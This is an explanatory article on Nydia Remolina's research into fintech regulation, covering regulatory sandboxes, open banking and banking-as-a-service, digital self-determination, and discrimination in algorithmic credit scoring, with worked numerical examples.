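# Nydia Remolina on AI governance, fintech regulation and algorithmic accountability

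## Career and approach to regulating financial technology

Nydia Remolina is a Colombian-trained lawyer who works on financial regulation, especially how regulators should respond when data and software take over work that banks and their staff used to do. She has been an assistant professor of law at Singapore Management University (SMU) since January 2022, and deputy director of its Centre for Commercial Law in Asia since July 2025. Her subjects include open banking (in which banks share customers' account data with other companies if the customers consent), credit scoring by machine learning, and the governance of AI in financial firms.

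She came to these subjects after working in the financial industry. In 2008 she joined the self-regulatory organisation of Colombia's securities market, a body that enforces rules on the market's members. In 2010, after a short time at the law firm DLA Piper, she moved to Bancolombia, a large Latin American financial group. She worked there first on treasury and derivatives and then, from 2011 to 2015, as manager of regulation and policy affairs. She took a master's degree at Stanford in 2016, spent about a year in the New York office of the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell, and in 2017 worked briefly as a senior adviser to the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries that works on economic policy. She joined SMU as a research associate in 2019. She is completing a doctorate at the University of Zurich on systemic risk, the risk that trouble in one part of the financial system spreads and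 disrupts the whole.

From 2017 to 2021, Remolina was also Bancolombia's legal adviser on digital transformation, innovation and policy affairs, so she was advising a large bank during roughly her first two years of research in Singapore. Her first papers on open banking and on fintech strategy date from that time, and both concern rules under which banks like Bancolombia compete with newcomers. The overlap is relevant but is not evidence of bias, and the experience probably helps her work.

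Remolina took an early academic interest in the cost of regulation. In 2014, while still at the bank, she wrote a chapter on what financial regulation costs in Colombia, according to her Singapore Management University (SMU) CV. In her Stanford thesis, supervised by the former US securities commissioner Joseph Grundfest, she examined whether Basel III had made Colombian loans more expensive. Basel III is the international standard for bank capital, the funding that comes from shareholders, who take losses before depositors do. Shareholders want a higher return than depositors, so a bank that must raise more capital may charge borrowers more. Hypothetically, if shareholders expect 12% and depositors accept 4%, moving two percentage points of funding from deposits to shares adds 0.16 points to the bank's funding cost. The effect is smaller if investors accept lower returns from a safer bank,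 so measuring it requires data. Remolina returned to the question in a 2019 article on the "dark side" of implementing the Basel rules, written with her SMU colleague Aurelio Gurrea-Martínez.

### What financial technology changes for a regulator

Banks do financial intermediation, which means channelling money from people who have some to spare to people who need it. A bank takes deposits, lends to borrowers it thinks will probably repay, and bears the loss when it judges badly. It earns most of its income from the difference between the interest it charges and the interest it pays.

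Fintech is technological innovation that could change how firms provide financial services, with a material effect on markets and institutions. This is roughly the definition of the Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial authorities, and SUERF (2023), a European association for research on money and finance, also uses it. A fintech company may be a bank without branches, or it may take over one part of a financial service, such as the payment or the lending decision. Customers can gain from the competition this creates. Okuda and Vasilyev (2026, *Digital Banks*) studied more than 8,000 banks across 208 countries and jurisdictions and found that the entry and growth of digital banks narrowed older banks' interest margins, mainly by forcing them to compete harder for deposits.

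A newcomer can also be cheaper through regulatory arbitrage, which means doing the same business under lighter rules by choosing a different legal form, licence or country. A company that arranges loans through an app but holds no banking licence may escape costs that a bank has to bear. In *Regulatory Sandboxes*, a sceptical review of ten years' experience, Hilary Allen (2025) argues that fintech profits often come from this arbitrage and not from any technical advantage. Allen cites Rohit Chopra, a former head of the US consumer finance regulator, who remarked that lawyers, not technologists, sometimes create the value. A regulator looking at a new product therefore has to work out whether it is cheaper because it is better or because it avoids a rule, and it may well be both.

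The authority that supervises financial technology varies by country. In Singapore it is the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), which is both the central bank and the supervisor of the whole financial industry, as HKUST's *Hong Kong Towards a Leading Global FinTech Hub* explains. Much of Remolina's later work uses MAS as its main case.

### A menu of strategies

In *Global Challenges and Regulatory Strategies to Fintech*, Gurrea-Martínez and Remolina (2020) set out the most common ways regulators around the world respond to fintech. Regulators can ban a product, stay passive, or give permission case by case, and they or the legislature can adopt new legislation. Regulators can also use what Remolina and her co-author call more interactive approaches: innovation offices, where a firm can ask how the rules apply to it; accelerators, which help young firms develop; and sandboxes, which let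 firms test products on real customers under relaxed or tailored rules. The World Bank uses a similar list, running from "wait-and-see" through "test-and-learn" to innovation facilitators.

Each of these approaches has drawbacks. A ban protects people from bad products but also denies them good ones. Passivity takes little effort from the regulator until something goes wrong. Legislation gives everyone the same rule but comes late and is soon outdated. The European Commission, for example, proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Case-by-case permission is quicker, but rivals may fairly ask why they did not get the same terms. The interactive approaches take a lot of staff time. A regulator can also combine approaches. Singapore passed a single Payment Services Act in 2019, and MAS has also published guidance on how existing rules apply to digital token sales and automated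 investment advice, and runs sandboxes.

Gurrea-Martínez and Remolina decline to rank the strategies. They argue that the desirable one depends on the regulator's goals and priorities and on the features of the country, so no single solution fits everywhere. This position is sensible but rather hard to prove wrong, since one can defend almost any choice by pointing to some local circumstance. It is mostly an argument against copying another country's strategy. Remolina spoke on the same subject at Ecuador's National Assembly in July 2022, as an expert witness in its debate on a fintech bill.

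Regulators have copied one another a great deal, above all in adopting the regulatory sandbox. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) announced the first in 2015, and by 2021 there were 73 in 57 countries, according to *The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry* (Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan, 2022). Europe has been more hesitant. *Choosing Not to Experiment* (2026) counts sandboxes in eleven of the thirty jurisdictions in the EU and the wider European Economic Area, and treats the decision not to have one as a choice of policy instrument rather than a failure to modernise.

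### How a regulatory sandbox works

The regulator first decides what the sandbox is for, which firms may apply and what limits tests must stay within. CGAP's *What Should We Realistically Expect from Regulatory Sandboxes?* describes these as the basic design choices. Firms then apply, often in batches, and the regulator picks some of them. Allen points out that regulators often have few established criteria for choosing.

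Next the regulator and the firm settle the terms. In Singapore, according to Asia Law Network's *FinTech is on the rise globally*, MAS relaxes specific requirements and confines the effects of any failure to the trial group. Knight and Mitchell, in *The Sandbox Paradox*, list the usual conditions: a time limit, a cap on the number of consumers, provisions for protecting and compensating them, and a duty to share information with the regulator. The amount of tailoring depends on the product. MAS has one track for complicated business models and a faster one, Sandbox Express, for low-risk products that the market already understands. HKUST reports that a firm using Sandbox Express can start testing within 21 days of applying.

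The firm then runs the live test while the regulator's staff watch and advise. At the end, the firm is supposed to leave and either comply with the full rules or stop. The regulator may also conclude that a rule needs changing.

The last step does not always happen. Allen reports research by the law professor Doug Sarro on Canadian securities regulators, who admitted crypto trading platforms to their sandbox and kept supervising them with sandbox tools long after the platforms had nominally left. Sarro also found that the regulators tended to act on a risk only when it resembled a familiar one from traditional securities, or once consumers had been hurt badly enough to attract public attention. Relaxed rules that outlast the test begin to look like a lighter licence, which creates opportunities for regulatory arbitrage.

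### Remolina on sandboxes, and the evidence

Remolina has written and spoken about regulatory sandboxes several times. In January 2019 she published "Contextualizing Regulatory Sandboxes in Latin America" on the Fintech Policy Blog, when the region was debating whether to adopt them. *Regulatory Sandboxes in Latin America and the Caribbean for the FinTech Ecosystem* (2018), a discussion paper from the Inter-American Development Bank, had presented fintech as both a way to bring more people into the financial system and a challenge for supervisors. The 2020 article sets out her argument that a sandbox is one of several instruments and that its value depends on where it is used and what the regulator wants from it. In December 2021 she spoke on "The Conundrum of the regulatory sandbox promoting innovation: a critical approach to responsible AI" at a conference on money, power and AI at the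 University of New South Wales. Her work on credit scoring also proposes sandboxes for lending.

Even the meaning of "sandbox" depends on context. Colombia's financial supervisor has two, a supervisor's sandbox called laArenera and a regulatory sandbox called the "controlled testing space", and Lexir's *Del sandbox la innovacion financiera y otros demonios* (2023) says people often do not know there are two. Cullen International's *Regulatory sandboxes in the Americas are focused on fintech sector* (2023) reports that six of the countries it covered in the Americas had fintech sandboxes by mid-2023, but only Brazil and Colombia had specific regulation for them.

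The best evidence on what sandboxes have achieved comes from the UK and concerns the firms that entered them. In *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding*, Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues (2024) used differences in when firms entered the UK sandbox to isolate the effect of entry. After entering, firms raised 15% more capital, and their probability of raising any rose by 50%. They also survived more often and took out more patents.

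Hellmann and colleagues looked at the first five cohorts, from 2016 to 2019, and tried to separate two explanations. Either the sandbox picks firms that were better to begin with, or taking part improves them. They matched each sandbox firm with an outside start-up of the same industry and founding year, and estimated an equation of this form:

outcome = α + β × (ever admitted) + γ × (after entry) + controls

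Here β measures how sandbox firms differ from their matches, and γ measures what changes after they enter the sandbox. There was some evidence that sandbox firms were larger than their matches, for instance in number of employees, but they did not do significantly better after entry than before.

The two results conflict less than they seem to. Hellmann and colleagues had only 38 sandbox firms in their fundraising sample, so they could easily have missed a real gain of 15%. Cornelli and colleagues therefore offer better evidence that firms raise more money after entering a sandbox. Investors may have learned something about the firm, or the rules may have become clearer, but Allen notes that Cornelli and colleagues do not rule out that investors simply treat admission as the regulator's endorsement. If that explains most of the gain, some of it may come at the expense of firms the regulator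 did not choose, which is the unfairness to competitors that Knight and Mitchell warn about.

Against this, Hellmann and colleagues found that after one start-up entered the sandbox, more start-ups appeared in the same industry and those outside the sandbox raised more money. This is the most encouraging finding for sandboxes as public policy because it extends beyond the firms admitted. But some of the later growth might have happened anyway, because the FCA was admitting firms from the most active industries. Industries with a sandbox firm made up 5% of all industries in the entry data but held 51% of the high-growth companies.

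None of these studies measures whether customers were better off, and Allen notes that Cornelli and colleagues acknowledge this. Allen's central argument is that a decade of sandboxes has produced evidence that they help participants, but almost none that they help anyone else or improve regulation. The goal that matters most in the Latin American debate is financial inclusion. The best-known assessment of whether sandboxes promote it is *Early Lessons on Regulatory Innovations to Enable Inclusive FinTech* (2019), a joint report from the UNSGSA FinTech Working Group, part of a UN adviser's office, and CCAF, a Cambridge research centre. The report concluded that sandboxes are "neither necessary nor sufficient" for financial inclusion. Regulators could settle most of the questions that came up in tests without live testing, and an innovation office might achieve the same results for less money.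 Almost two-thirds of the regulators interviewed had significantly underestimated the resources a sandbox would need. MAS, which runs sandboxes itself, supported the report.

If the useful part of a sandbox is the conversation with the regulator rather than the waiver of rules, a country with a small, stretched supervisor should probably start with an innovation office, then consider the other options on the 2020 menu if it has resources left. Gurrea-Martínez and Remolina recommend nothing this definite, but it fits their reasoning. The conclusion is also provisional, because the detailed studies of firms come from the UK, which has a deep pool of investors, and their findings may not apply elsewhere. Sandboxes have also had little success across borders. When an international network of regulators tried joint cross-border tests, 38 firms applied, nine passed the assessment and two reached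 live testing, and there was no second round.

The same issues now arise for AI. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, required every member state to set up or share an AI sandbox by August 2026, and Colombia has run one for AI projects that build in privacy from the start. Allen opposes the trend, partly on the ground that generative AI offers too little benefit to justify relaxing rules. That objection relies on the failings of 2024 models and is now less convincing. Allen's doubts about how much regulators learn from sandboxes still hold, because participation is voluntary. A lender that is confident its scoring model complies with the law, or believes the law does not cover it, has no reason to apply, so the regulator does not learn about it.

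## Control over financial data: open banking, the pandemic and digital self-determination

Some governments require banks to take part in open banking, whereas firms can choose whether to enter a sandbox. Under these rules, a bank must share a customer's account data with another company if the customer asks. Remolina has written about open banking since 2019, and her view has shifted as companies have moved from using banks' data to using banks' infrastructure.

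### One customer's data

Suppose a customer in London has accounts at two banks and wants an app that shows all her spending in one place. She first gives her consent in the app. The company that runs it must be authorised by the FCA and listed in the Open Banking Directory. The app then contacts each bank through an application programming interface (API), a fixed way for one program to request something from another. Each request goes to an endpoint, the address where the bank makes that kind of data available. The bank checks that the request comes from an authorised company and that the customer has agreed, then sends the data. The app sorts her payments into categories such as rent and food.

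This app only reads data. Others can also start a payment from the customer's account if she agrees. The EU's second Payment Services Directive, in force since January 2018, requires banks to allow both, and a 2017 British order requires the nine largest banks to share data in a standard format. Remolina points out in *Open banking* (2020), a working paper she first circulated in 2019, that "open" does not mean free or unrestricted. The owner of an open API can charge for it and limit how often others call it. The older alternative is screen scraping, in which the customer gives the company her password and its software copies the data shown in her account. Remolina objects that this gives customers no real control over what they share and leaves it unclear who is liable after a fraud.

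If the company wants to offer its customer an account and a debit card, it could apply for a banking licence, which takes time and a lot of capital. Or it could use banking-as-a-service, in which a licensed bank lets other companies offer banking products through its infrastructure. The card carries the app's name, but the licensed bank, which the customer may never have heard of, holds her money.

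### A new form of intermediation?

Remolina argues that open banking and banking-as-a-service are a new form of financial intermediation. Outside companies can draw payments directly from a customer's account, large technology companies can enter finance, and banks become platforms on which others build. She does not expect banks to disappear, because an institution with a regulated balance sheet still has to turn deposits into loans and bear the risk.

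That concession weakens the claim considerably. If intermediation means channelling money from savers to borrowers, the budgeting app does none of it. It takes no deposits, makes no loans and loses nothing when a borrower defaults. Under banking-as-a-service, the bank still takes the deposits, makes the loans and bears the losses.

Remolina also finds a precedent for open banking in non-bank correspondents, which are shops, pharmacies and petrol stations that take deposits and pay out cash on a bank's behalf. The model emerged in Brazil in 2000, and Latin America came to have 136 such outlets for every 100,000 adults, according to a BBVA study she cites. She calls letting third parties serve a bank's customers "nothing new". In her view, open banking differs because the outside company can choose the API it wants without a partnership with the bank. This is true where the law compels banks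 to share data, but banking-as-a-service still depends on contracts.

A better distinction is probably that a correspondent works under the bank's name, whereas in banking-as-a-service the bank often works under another company's. Dan Awrey, a Cornell law professor who wrote *Banking, Technology, and Instability* (2026), makes this point on the podcast Bank Nerd Corner, in *What Regulators Got Wrong with Banking as a Service* (2026). He describes the model as traditional outsourcing turned around, since consumers know the app and may not know that a bank is involved. So the function is old, but a different company now deals with the customer. Sometimes that company, or another one between it and the bank, also keeps the record of how much each customer owns.

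### The risk of concentration

British and European authorities promoted open banking as a way to increase competition. Remolina thinks they understated the chance that it will reduce competition instead, and she calls it a possible "Trojan horse" for large technology companies. These companies already have millions of customers and extensive data about them. Bank data would help them make better offers, which would attract more customers and so produce more data. They could also subsidise their financial products from their other businesses until rivals gave up, a danger the Financial Stability Board has raised. Banks that lost income this way would retain less profit and have less capital to absorb losses.

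Others have reached similar conclusions. Awrey and Joshua Macey, whom Verhulst (2023) quotes in *Operationalizing digital self-determination*, expect open finance to help competition at first but to leave one or a few data aggregators with enormous market power. Zunzunegui (2024), in *Towards data driven open finance*, examines the EU's proposal to extend data sharing to all of finance and concludes that platforms will dominate. These are predictions from the economics of data, and none of them measures how market shares changed after open banking arrived. When Remolina wrote in 2019, the big Chinese technology groups still provided less than 1% of total credit.

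She also warns that each extra company holding the data is another target for hackers and may be outside the financial regulator's authority. European lawmakers, she adds, wrote their payment and data protection rules separately, which has left firms to reconcile them.

Remolina recommends reciprocity, under which a company that receives bank data must share its own if the customer asks. She also thinks regulators should let banks charge for data. Both positions suit established banks, and she was advising one at the time. The case for reciprocity is still strong. Without it, an online retailer can obtain a customer's bank records while her bank has no right to her shopping history, so data flows towards the companies that already have the most. Charging is harder to defend, because the cost would fall most heavily on the small newcomers that open banking is supposed to help.

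### Should governments make banks share?

The 2019 paper compares three regulatory models. Singapore, Japan and India encouraged data sharing, while the EU, the UK and Australia required it. Some regulators used a sandbox, including Singapore, where MAS launched APIX in 2018. APIX is a cross-border marketplace where banks and fintech companies can find each other and test connections.

Remolina argues that forcing firms to share data is often the wrong choice, particularly where there are few fintech companies to use it. Her main example is Mexico, whose fintech law obliged all financial firms to share data. By 2019 the law had produced little beyond a pilot with twelve APIs, eight of which covered cash machines and branches. In the EU, only 59% of 442 banks had met a March 2019 deadline to provide test facilities. By contrast, the Singaporean bank DBS voluntarily launched 155 APIs in one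 month in 2017.

This evidence is thin. The number of APIs does not show how many customers use them, and the European deadline had only just passed. India is also an awkward example of a market-led approach, because a national payments body built its instant payment system with the central bank's authorisation. That system was carrying an average of 877 million transactions a month, which could equally support the case for public infrastructure.

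Remolina returned to the comparison in *Open finance* (2023), which covers data-sharing for all kinds of financial products. She replaced the sandbox model with a "cross-border promotional approach" that only Singapore had adopted, and grouped Hong Kong and the United States with Singapore as market-based. She still holds that no model is automatically superior, but adds that the evidence seems to favour the market-based one. In 2019 she was more careful, writing that the shortage of open APIs in compulsory regimes was not necessarily evidence for the alternative. Her earlier caution seems right, because governments may leave data sharing to the market precisely where banks are already good at technology, in which case those banks would have done well under either model. Research on sandboxes has the same selection problem.

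### When the company in the middle fails

Synapse Financial Technologies, a California company, connected small banks to fintech apps. According to *The Synapse Collapse Exposes Why the World Needs Stronger Fintech Regulation*, it charged both sides for compliance work, payment routing and keeping the ledger. Most of its business fell under rules for brokers, agents and technology firms, not deposit-takers. Synapse collapsed in 2024. The law firm Bilzin (2026) reports that thousands of accounts were frozen, tens of millions of dollars remained unreconciled, and banks and fintech companies sued one another over the missing money.

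Suppose the ledger of the company in the middle shows that an app's customers own $10 million, but the bank's pooled account contains only $9 million. If no one else knows who owns what, the bank cannot work out whose million is missing. It may then have to stop all the customers from withdrawing, including those whose money is there.

Synapse is the central case in *From open banking to banking-as-a-service* (2026), which *Law, Innovation and Technology* accepted in November 2025 and Remolina summarised in a 2025 post on Oxford's law faculty blog. In 2019 she had presented banking-as-a-service as the next stage of open banking, and had counted it as an advantage that a company could launch a product quickly without the licence, board and capital it would once have needed. By 2025 she saw that the same freedom left a gap in supervision. She now separates sharing data from sharing functions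 such as payments and lending, and argues that rules written for the first are inadequate for the second. Rules on who may read an account do not determine who must repay the customer when the company in the middle fails.

She proposes licensing, clear liability, operational resilience, prudential standards (rules that keep a firm financially sound) and safeguards for the whole system. Her tone is very different from 2019, but the positions are compatible because her earlier doubts were about requiring banks to share data, while the new duties would fall largely on intermediaries.

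Remolina argues that private contracts cannot solve the problem, because consumers cannot see the risks and a contract between two firms does not stop a failure from spreading to others. That is a good argument for a public rule, but the rule could bind banks instead of requiring licences for intermediaries. A regulator could require each bank to keep its own daily record of every customer's balance and to be responsible for any shortfall. The bank's existing supervisor could enforce this without a new licence. However, it would make banks more reluctant to work with small companies, and it would do less than licensing to address dependence on a few shared technology providers, which Remolina also worries about.

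No jurisdiction she reviews has a complete answer. The EU now oversees some technology providers but leaves most of these intermediaries outside its prudential rules. US federal agencies asked for comments on bank-fintech partnerships in mid-2024 but had produced no comprehensive framework when Remolina wrote in September 2025. China made Ant Group, the payments and lending company, restructure under stricter supervision. In Singapore, open banking was still voluntary. The Payment Services Act licensed many payment providers, but liability remained unclear when an intermediary never held customers' money. In the August 2026 version of her article, Remolina still includes Singapore in the review from which she concludes that open banking regimes are inadequate for these risks.

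### Data in the pandemic

Remolina wrote *Towards a data-driven financial system* (2020) in the first months of COVID-19. She argued that the pandemic had stopped many industries but had not slowed data-driven finance in the same way, and that banks and fintech companies were using data to respond to the crisis. In the 2022 version, a chapter in an Asian Development Bank book, she traces this to the digital infrastructure that emerged after the 2008 financial crisis. According to Singapore Management University's *Broke challenger bank woke challenger money*, she also thought banks were getting too little useful insight from their data. She proposed a "data operating model" that links open banking, cloud computing and machine learning.

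In *Fintech's pandemic-related boost to financial inclusion*, Beirne and Zhang present faster adoption of digital finance during the pandemic as a theme of the whole book, which they edited. The early evidence on machine learning was more tentative. A paper in *European Economy* used a Bank of England survey to suggest that machine learning could become more important in UK banking. Surveying banks during an emergency is a reasonable way to learn their plans, but it provides poor evidence of which changes lasted or whether customers benefited.

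Remolina warned that the change brought many risks for consumers and for financial stability, and that regulators would have to balance conflicting objectives. In lending, for example, a model trained on data from before 2020 might treat a restaurant's sudden loss of income as a sign of bad management, even though the government had ordered it to close. More data would not correct the error if all of it came from normal times.

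She also worked on pandemic data outside finance with Mark Findlay, who directed Singapore Management University's Centre for AI and Data Governance. Their 2020 paper, "Regulating Personal Data Usage in COVID-19 Control Conditions", became a book chapter in 2022. The university's list of her publications includes a May 2020 blog post, written with Findlay and two colleagues, on the responsible use of mass data and on surveillance and tracing systems after the crisis. Contact tracing is a hard case for individual consent because someone who agrees to share a list of the people she has met also shares information about them without their agreement.

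### Digital self-determination

Bank records contain information about other people too. Suppose the London customer receives rent from a flatmate and sends money to her mother every month. When she shares her account data with an app, she also shares part of their finances.

Remolina and Findlay (2021), in *The Paths to Digital Self-Determination*, ask whether self-determination is still possible in a society that runs on data about people. Digital self-determination means that people and communities should be able to shape how data about them is accessed and used, beyond giving or refusing consent. The framework builds on older theories of self-determination. Verhulst, who draws on it, starts from Kant's duty to respect the dignity and autonomy of others, then adds the psychology of motivation, in which making one's own decisions matters for well-being, and international law, which gives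 peoples the right to determine their political status.

The "self" in this theory is relational. Findlay (2022) argues in *12 FAQs on Digital Self-Determination* that data is essentially messages between people, so decisions about it cannot concern one individual alone. The London customer's case shows how this view separates the theory from its main rivals.

Consent lets a person accept or refuse the use of her data. Verhulst objects that this choice is too crude, that people rarely learn enough about later uses of their data, and that consent neglects the effects on groups. Ownership would let her treat the data as property, but a rent payment involving a flatmate belongs to the flatmate's history as much as to her own. Data sovereignty puts data under the control of a political entity, usually a state, which could keep her records in the country without giving her any say over them. Open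 banking comes closest to data portability, the ability to move one's data elsewhere. Findlay wants people to also have choices about how others manage the data, wherever it is held.

In practice, the customer might be able to see every company that holds her records. She could let them use the records for budgeting but not for marketing, and change her mind later. She might also share the records with a lender, since account data can help people with short credit histories. The app's users could bargain with its provider as a group, which would at least give the flatmate a chance of being represented.

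Supporters of digital self-determination disagree about how far it should replace existing law. Findlay presents it as a move away from rights, ownership and sovereignty. Verhulst includes rights in the definition, and Marcucci and Verhulst, in *Situating Digital Self-Determination (DSD)*, describe it as a complement to the existing models. The complementary version is safer for the customer, because she could still withdraw her consent if the company ignored everything else.

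### Is it too vague to enforce?

A regulator would struggle to say what counts as a breach of digital self-determination. The International Network on Digital Self-Determination's *What is Digital Self-Determination?* refers to empowering people to decide how their data is managed "in ways that benefit themselves and society", which leaves open what happens when individual and social benefits conflict. Verhulst defends some "productive ambiguity", arguing that a voluntary approach has to suit its context, but accepts that self-regulation is weak on enforcement, which will need special attention.

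Findlay relies more on incentives, arguing that companies that treat people respectfully should get access to more data with fewer disputes, and that governments will impose more rules if companies refuse. Findlay expects these gains to outweigh the costs, and compares businesses' fears to those that greeted compulsory patent licensing, which Findlay says invigorated the market in the end. But the law imposed those licences against patent owners' wishes, so their success, if they did succeed, supports legal compulsion rather than incentives. A company that already profits from data its customers do not know it has would gain little by inviting them to negotiate.

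Verhulst offers more practical tools. In a data assembly, such as one held in New York in 2020, residents and officials discuss the terms on which organisations may reuse data. Intermediaries can bargain for people who have little power alone, though the intermediaries may become powerful themselves. A code of conduct can have a monitoring body that punishes members who break the code. The project also held working sessions, called studios, on particular uses of data, including one on open finance and one on migration. These can establish what terms people want, but they cannot bind a company that does not take part.

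The Swiss foreign ministry funded the project. It also helped produce the 2022 report from which Verhulst takes the definition of a data space, a structure for sharing data that can give participants some control over its use. The ministry therefore had a policy interest in the idea, and most of the published support for it comes from people in the same network.

Digital self-determination may be easiest to enforce in open banking, because a regulator already controls access to the data. A British app needs authorisation from the FCA to access a bank's data. The FCA could make access conditional on a few specific terms, such as separate permission for marketing and a list of every company that has received the data. That would turn part of digital self-determination into ordinary regulation, which Findlay hopes to avoid, but it would give customers terms they could hold the company to.

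## Accountability for credit algorithms and Singapore's testing tools

An open banking customer can choose which lender sees her account data, but that choice does not help her find out why the lender turned her down. Lenders increasingly use algorithmic credit scoring, which applies machine learning to large sets of traditional and alternative data to estimate whether a borrower will repay. Traditional data is mostly the record of past debts in a credit file, while alternative data comes from outside the file, such as phone use, location or social media activity.

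Remolina's main work on the subject is *The Role of Financial Regulators in the Governance of Algorithmic Credit Scoring* (2022), a working paper. She identifies four problems: lenders can discriminate without anyone noticing, applicants cannot learn why a lender refused them, people with little credit history stay excluded, and some lenders escape the rules that bind banks. She compares the approaches of Kenya, Brazil, Australia, the United States, the EU, the UK, Hong Kong and Singapore, argues that none of them solves these problems, and proposes a remedy for each problem.

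In her abstract, which appears in Public Citizen's *Remolina paper on the role of financial regulators in the governance*, Remolina writes that better algorithms, unbiased data, fair lending regulation and AI governance guidelines do not solve the problems. She says her own proposals aim to solve them "in any jurisdiction", although two years earlier she had argued that no single response to fintech fits every country. She overstates the contrast, because her first proposal, compulsory testing for discrimination, is also a kind of fair lending regulation. It makes more sense to treat the proposals as a list of what existing rules leave out.

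### Leaving out gender

Some regulators try to prevent discrimination by telling lenders not to ask about characteristics such as gender or race. According to SMU City Perspectives' *Financial regulation in the age of AI* (2022), Remolina examined this approach using both traditional and alternative data from about 17,000 observations of loan applicants. Controlling the model's inputs did not prevent unfair discrimination, because other variables carried the same information.

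*AI Governance and Risk Management* (2025), a set of Remolina's lecture slides, includes figures that are probably from the same study. Among otherwise similar borrowers, being male raised the likelihood of default by an average of 1.23%. When she removed gender, the model's coefficient on education fell. Remolina does not name the dataset in the slides, and SMU's account identifies neither the lender nor the country, so other researchers would have trouble checking the result.

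The coefficient fell because of omitted-variable bias, in which the variables that remain in a model pick up the effect of one that is missing. Suppose a simple model is

default risk = a + b × education + c × male

and suppose that, on average across the applicants,

male = d + e × education

If the lender drops gender, the coefficient on education changes from b to b + c × e. In Remolina's data, c is positive because men defaulted more, and e is negative, apparently because the men had less education, so the coefficient falls, as she found. Education then appears to reduce defaults more than it does, partly because educated applicants are less likely to be men.

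An invented example shows how this affects loan decisions. A lender has 100 female and 100 male applicants, of whom five women and ten men would default. Phone type has no effect of its own on repayment, but 80 of the women and only 20 of the men have phone A, and everyone else has phone B. The lender approves anyone whose estimated risk is below 8%. If the model includes gender, it estimates a 5% risk for every woman and 10% for every man, so the lender approves all the women and none of the men.

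Now the lender deletes gender. The expected number of defaults among the 100 people with phone A is 80 × 5% + 20 × 10% = 6. Among the 100 with phone B it is 20 × 5% + 80 × 10% = 9. The model predicts a default rate of 6% for phone A users and 9% for phone B users, so the lender approves only the first group. It accepts 80% of the women and 20% of the men without knowing anyone's gender. Deleting gender also harms the 20 women with phone B, who are as likely to repay as the other women and would have got loans when the model used gender.

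Phones are a realistic example because the Center for Financial Inclusion's *Reducing bias in algorithmic decisions cannot rely on blind approaches* lists phone type and installed apps as possible proxies for gender or age. The lender could also delete phone type, but Remolina argues that removing proxies does not work either, because variables such as education and income are correlated with so many others.

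The credit researchers Andreeva and Matuszyk found a similar pattern in car loans from a European bank. Gender was statistically significant in the scoring model. Removing it did not affect the model's accuracy but changed the proportions of women and men the bank would accept. They point out that a ban on using gender does not necessarily benefit women.

So there is good reason to think that models can reconstruct a characteristic their designers removed. But the 1.23% figure describes how often men and women default, which is not by itself evidence of discrimination. A lender could treat both groups fairly and still find a difference.

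### Testing the results

Remolina proposes ex-post testing, which means checking a model's results for discrimination rather than restricting its input data. She would require every lender to test its models periodically and correct any problems it finds. This is a clear improvement on deleting variables, because the invented lender would discover its 80% and 20% approval rates in its first test.

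It would be less clear what to do about them. The model is biased against men if judged by approval rates. But the lender can also compare the scores with actual defaults. The model gives everyone with phone A a 6% risk of default and everyone with phone B a 9% risk, while in both groups 5% of women and 10% of men default. By this measure the model is biased against women, because it overstates their risk in both groups. Both calculations are correct, but they measure different things, and a law that only required lenders to "test for discrimination" would let each lender choose the result it preferred.

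One objection to comparing approval rates is that unequal rates may reflect unequal risk, as they were designed to in the example. A regulator that required equal approval rates there would make the lender either refuse safe women or accept riskier men. In real data, the difference in risk is uncertain. A group that pays higher interest may default more because of the interest, and a lender never sees whether the people it refused would have repaid.

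The regulator should probably choose the measures itself and require the lender to explain a gap in approval rates. A lender could defend the gap by showing that its variables predict default and that no equally accurate model would produce a smaller gap. Andreeva and Matuszyk's result suggests that the second condition matters. If two models are equally accurate but accept different proportions of women and men, the lender cannot justify its choice between them by accuracy alone.

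Testing also requires data that many lenders do not have. The Center for Financial Inclusion explains that even a very simple test needs the actual default rate, the scores of approved borrowers, and the characteristic being tested, such as gender or race. A lender that follows an instruction not to collect gender data cannot run this test for gender. Remolina's figures depend on a dataset that recorded gender.

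Regulators could let lenders collect the information for testing only and keep it away from the staff and software that decide on loans. Some applicants would reasonably distrust a lender that asked for their race and promised not to use it, so a credit bureau or the regulator might hold the data instead. The EU has moved towards permitting such uses. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that a July 2026 amendment to the AI Act extends the legal basis for processing personal data in certain bias detection. Remolina's proposal for compulsory testing needs a similar provision to work.

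### A right to know

A rejected applicant usually has no access to test results and wants to know about her own case. Remolina proposes a "right to know" the algorithm's outcomes, including opinion data and inferences, so that borrowers can verify and challenge a decision. An inference is a conclusion the lender draws about a person, such as a prediction that she will soon lose her job. Data protection law generally gives people access to the facts they supplied, but it is much less clear about access to what a company infers from those facts.

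Her best example is from Singapore, where data protection law lets an organisation refuse access to opinion data that it keeps solely to evaluate someone. In a 2021 case, HSBC had redacted data that its proprietary algorithm generated to determine whether a person was suitable for a credit card. The privacy regulator treated the output as opinion data. Remolina sees a similar gap in EU law, under which a company may avoid its duty to notify people when it infers data about them.

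Two objections to disclosure are not decisive against what Remolina asks for. Lenders say it would expose trade secrets, and The Regulatory Review's *A New Approach to Regulating Credit-Scoring AI* (2022) notes that even a model's owner may not fully understand it. But a bank can tell someone that it put her risk of default at 9% and believed she had moved house three times, without publishing its formula. She can then correct the number of moves if it is wrong.

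She would find it much harder to "verify" the 9%. Nobody can check a prediction about one person before the loan ends. In the invented example, a woman with phone B would learn her score but not that it overstates the risk for women generally, which only a comparison across many borrowers would show. Applicants may also respond to disclosure by changing whatever is easiest to change. If people with phone B bought phone A, the score would lose what little information it had, though the lender would arguably be at fault for relying on phones.

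The right to know is therefore good at catching factual errors but weak against group discrimination, while the reverse is true of ex-post testing. A country that adopted only one would leave much of the problem unaddressed.

### Thin files and uneven rules

Some people get low scores because the lender knows little about them. A person who has had one loan and missed one payment looks far worse than someone who missed one payment in twenty years of borrowing. Better algorithms do little for the first person, because the lender has refused people like her and so has no record of whether they would have repaid.

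Remolina proposes creating the missing data in a supervised sandbox, where lenders would lend to people with relatively low scores and see who repaid. For this to work, lenders should pick at random from the people they would normally refuse. If they pick the most promising ones, the new data will reflect the old model's scoring.

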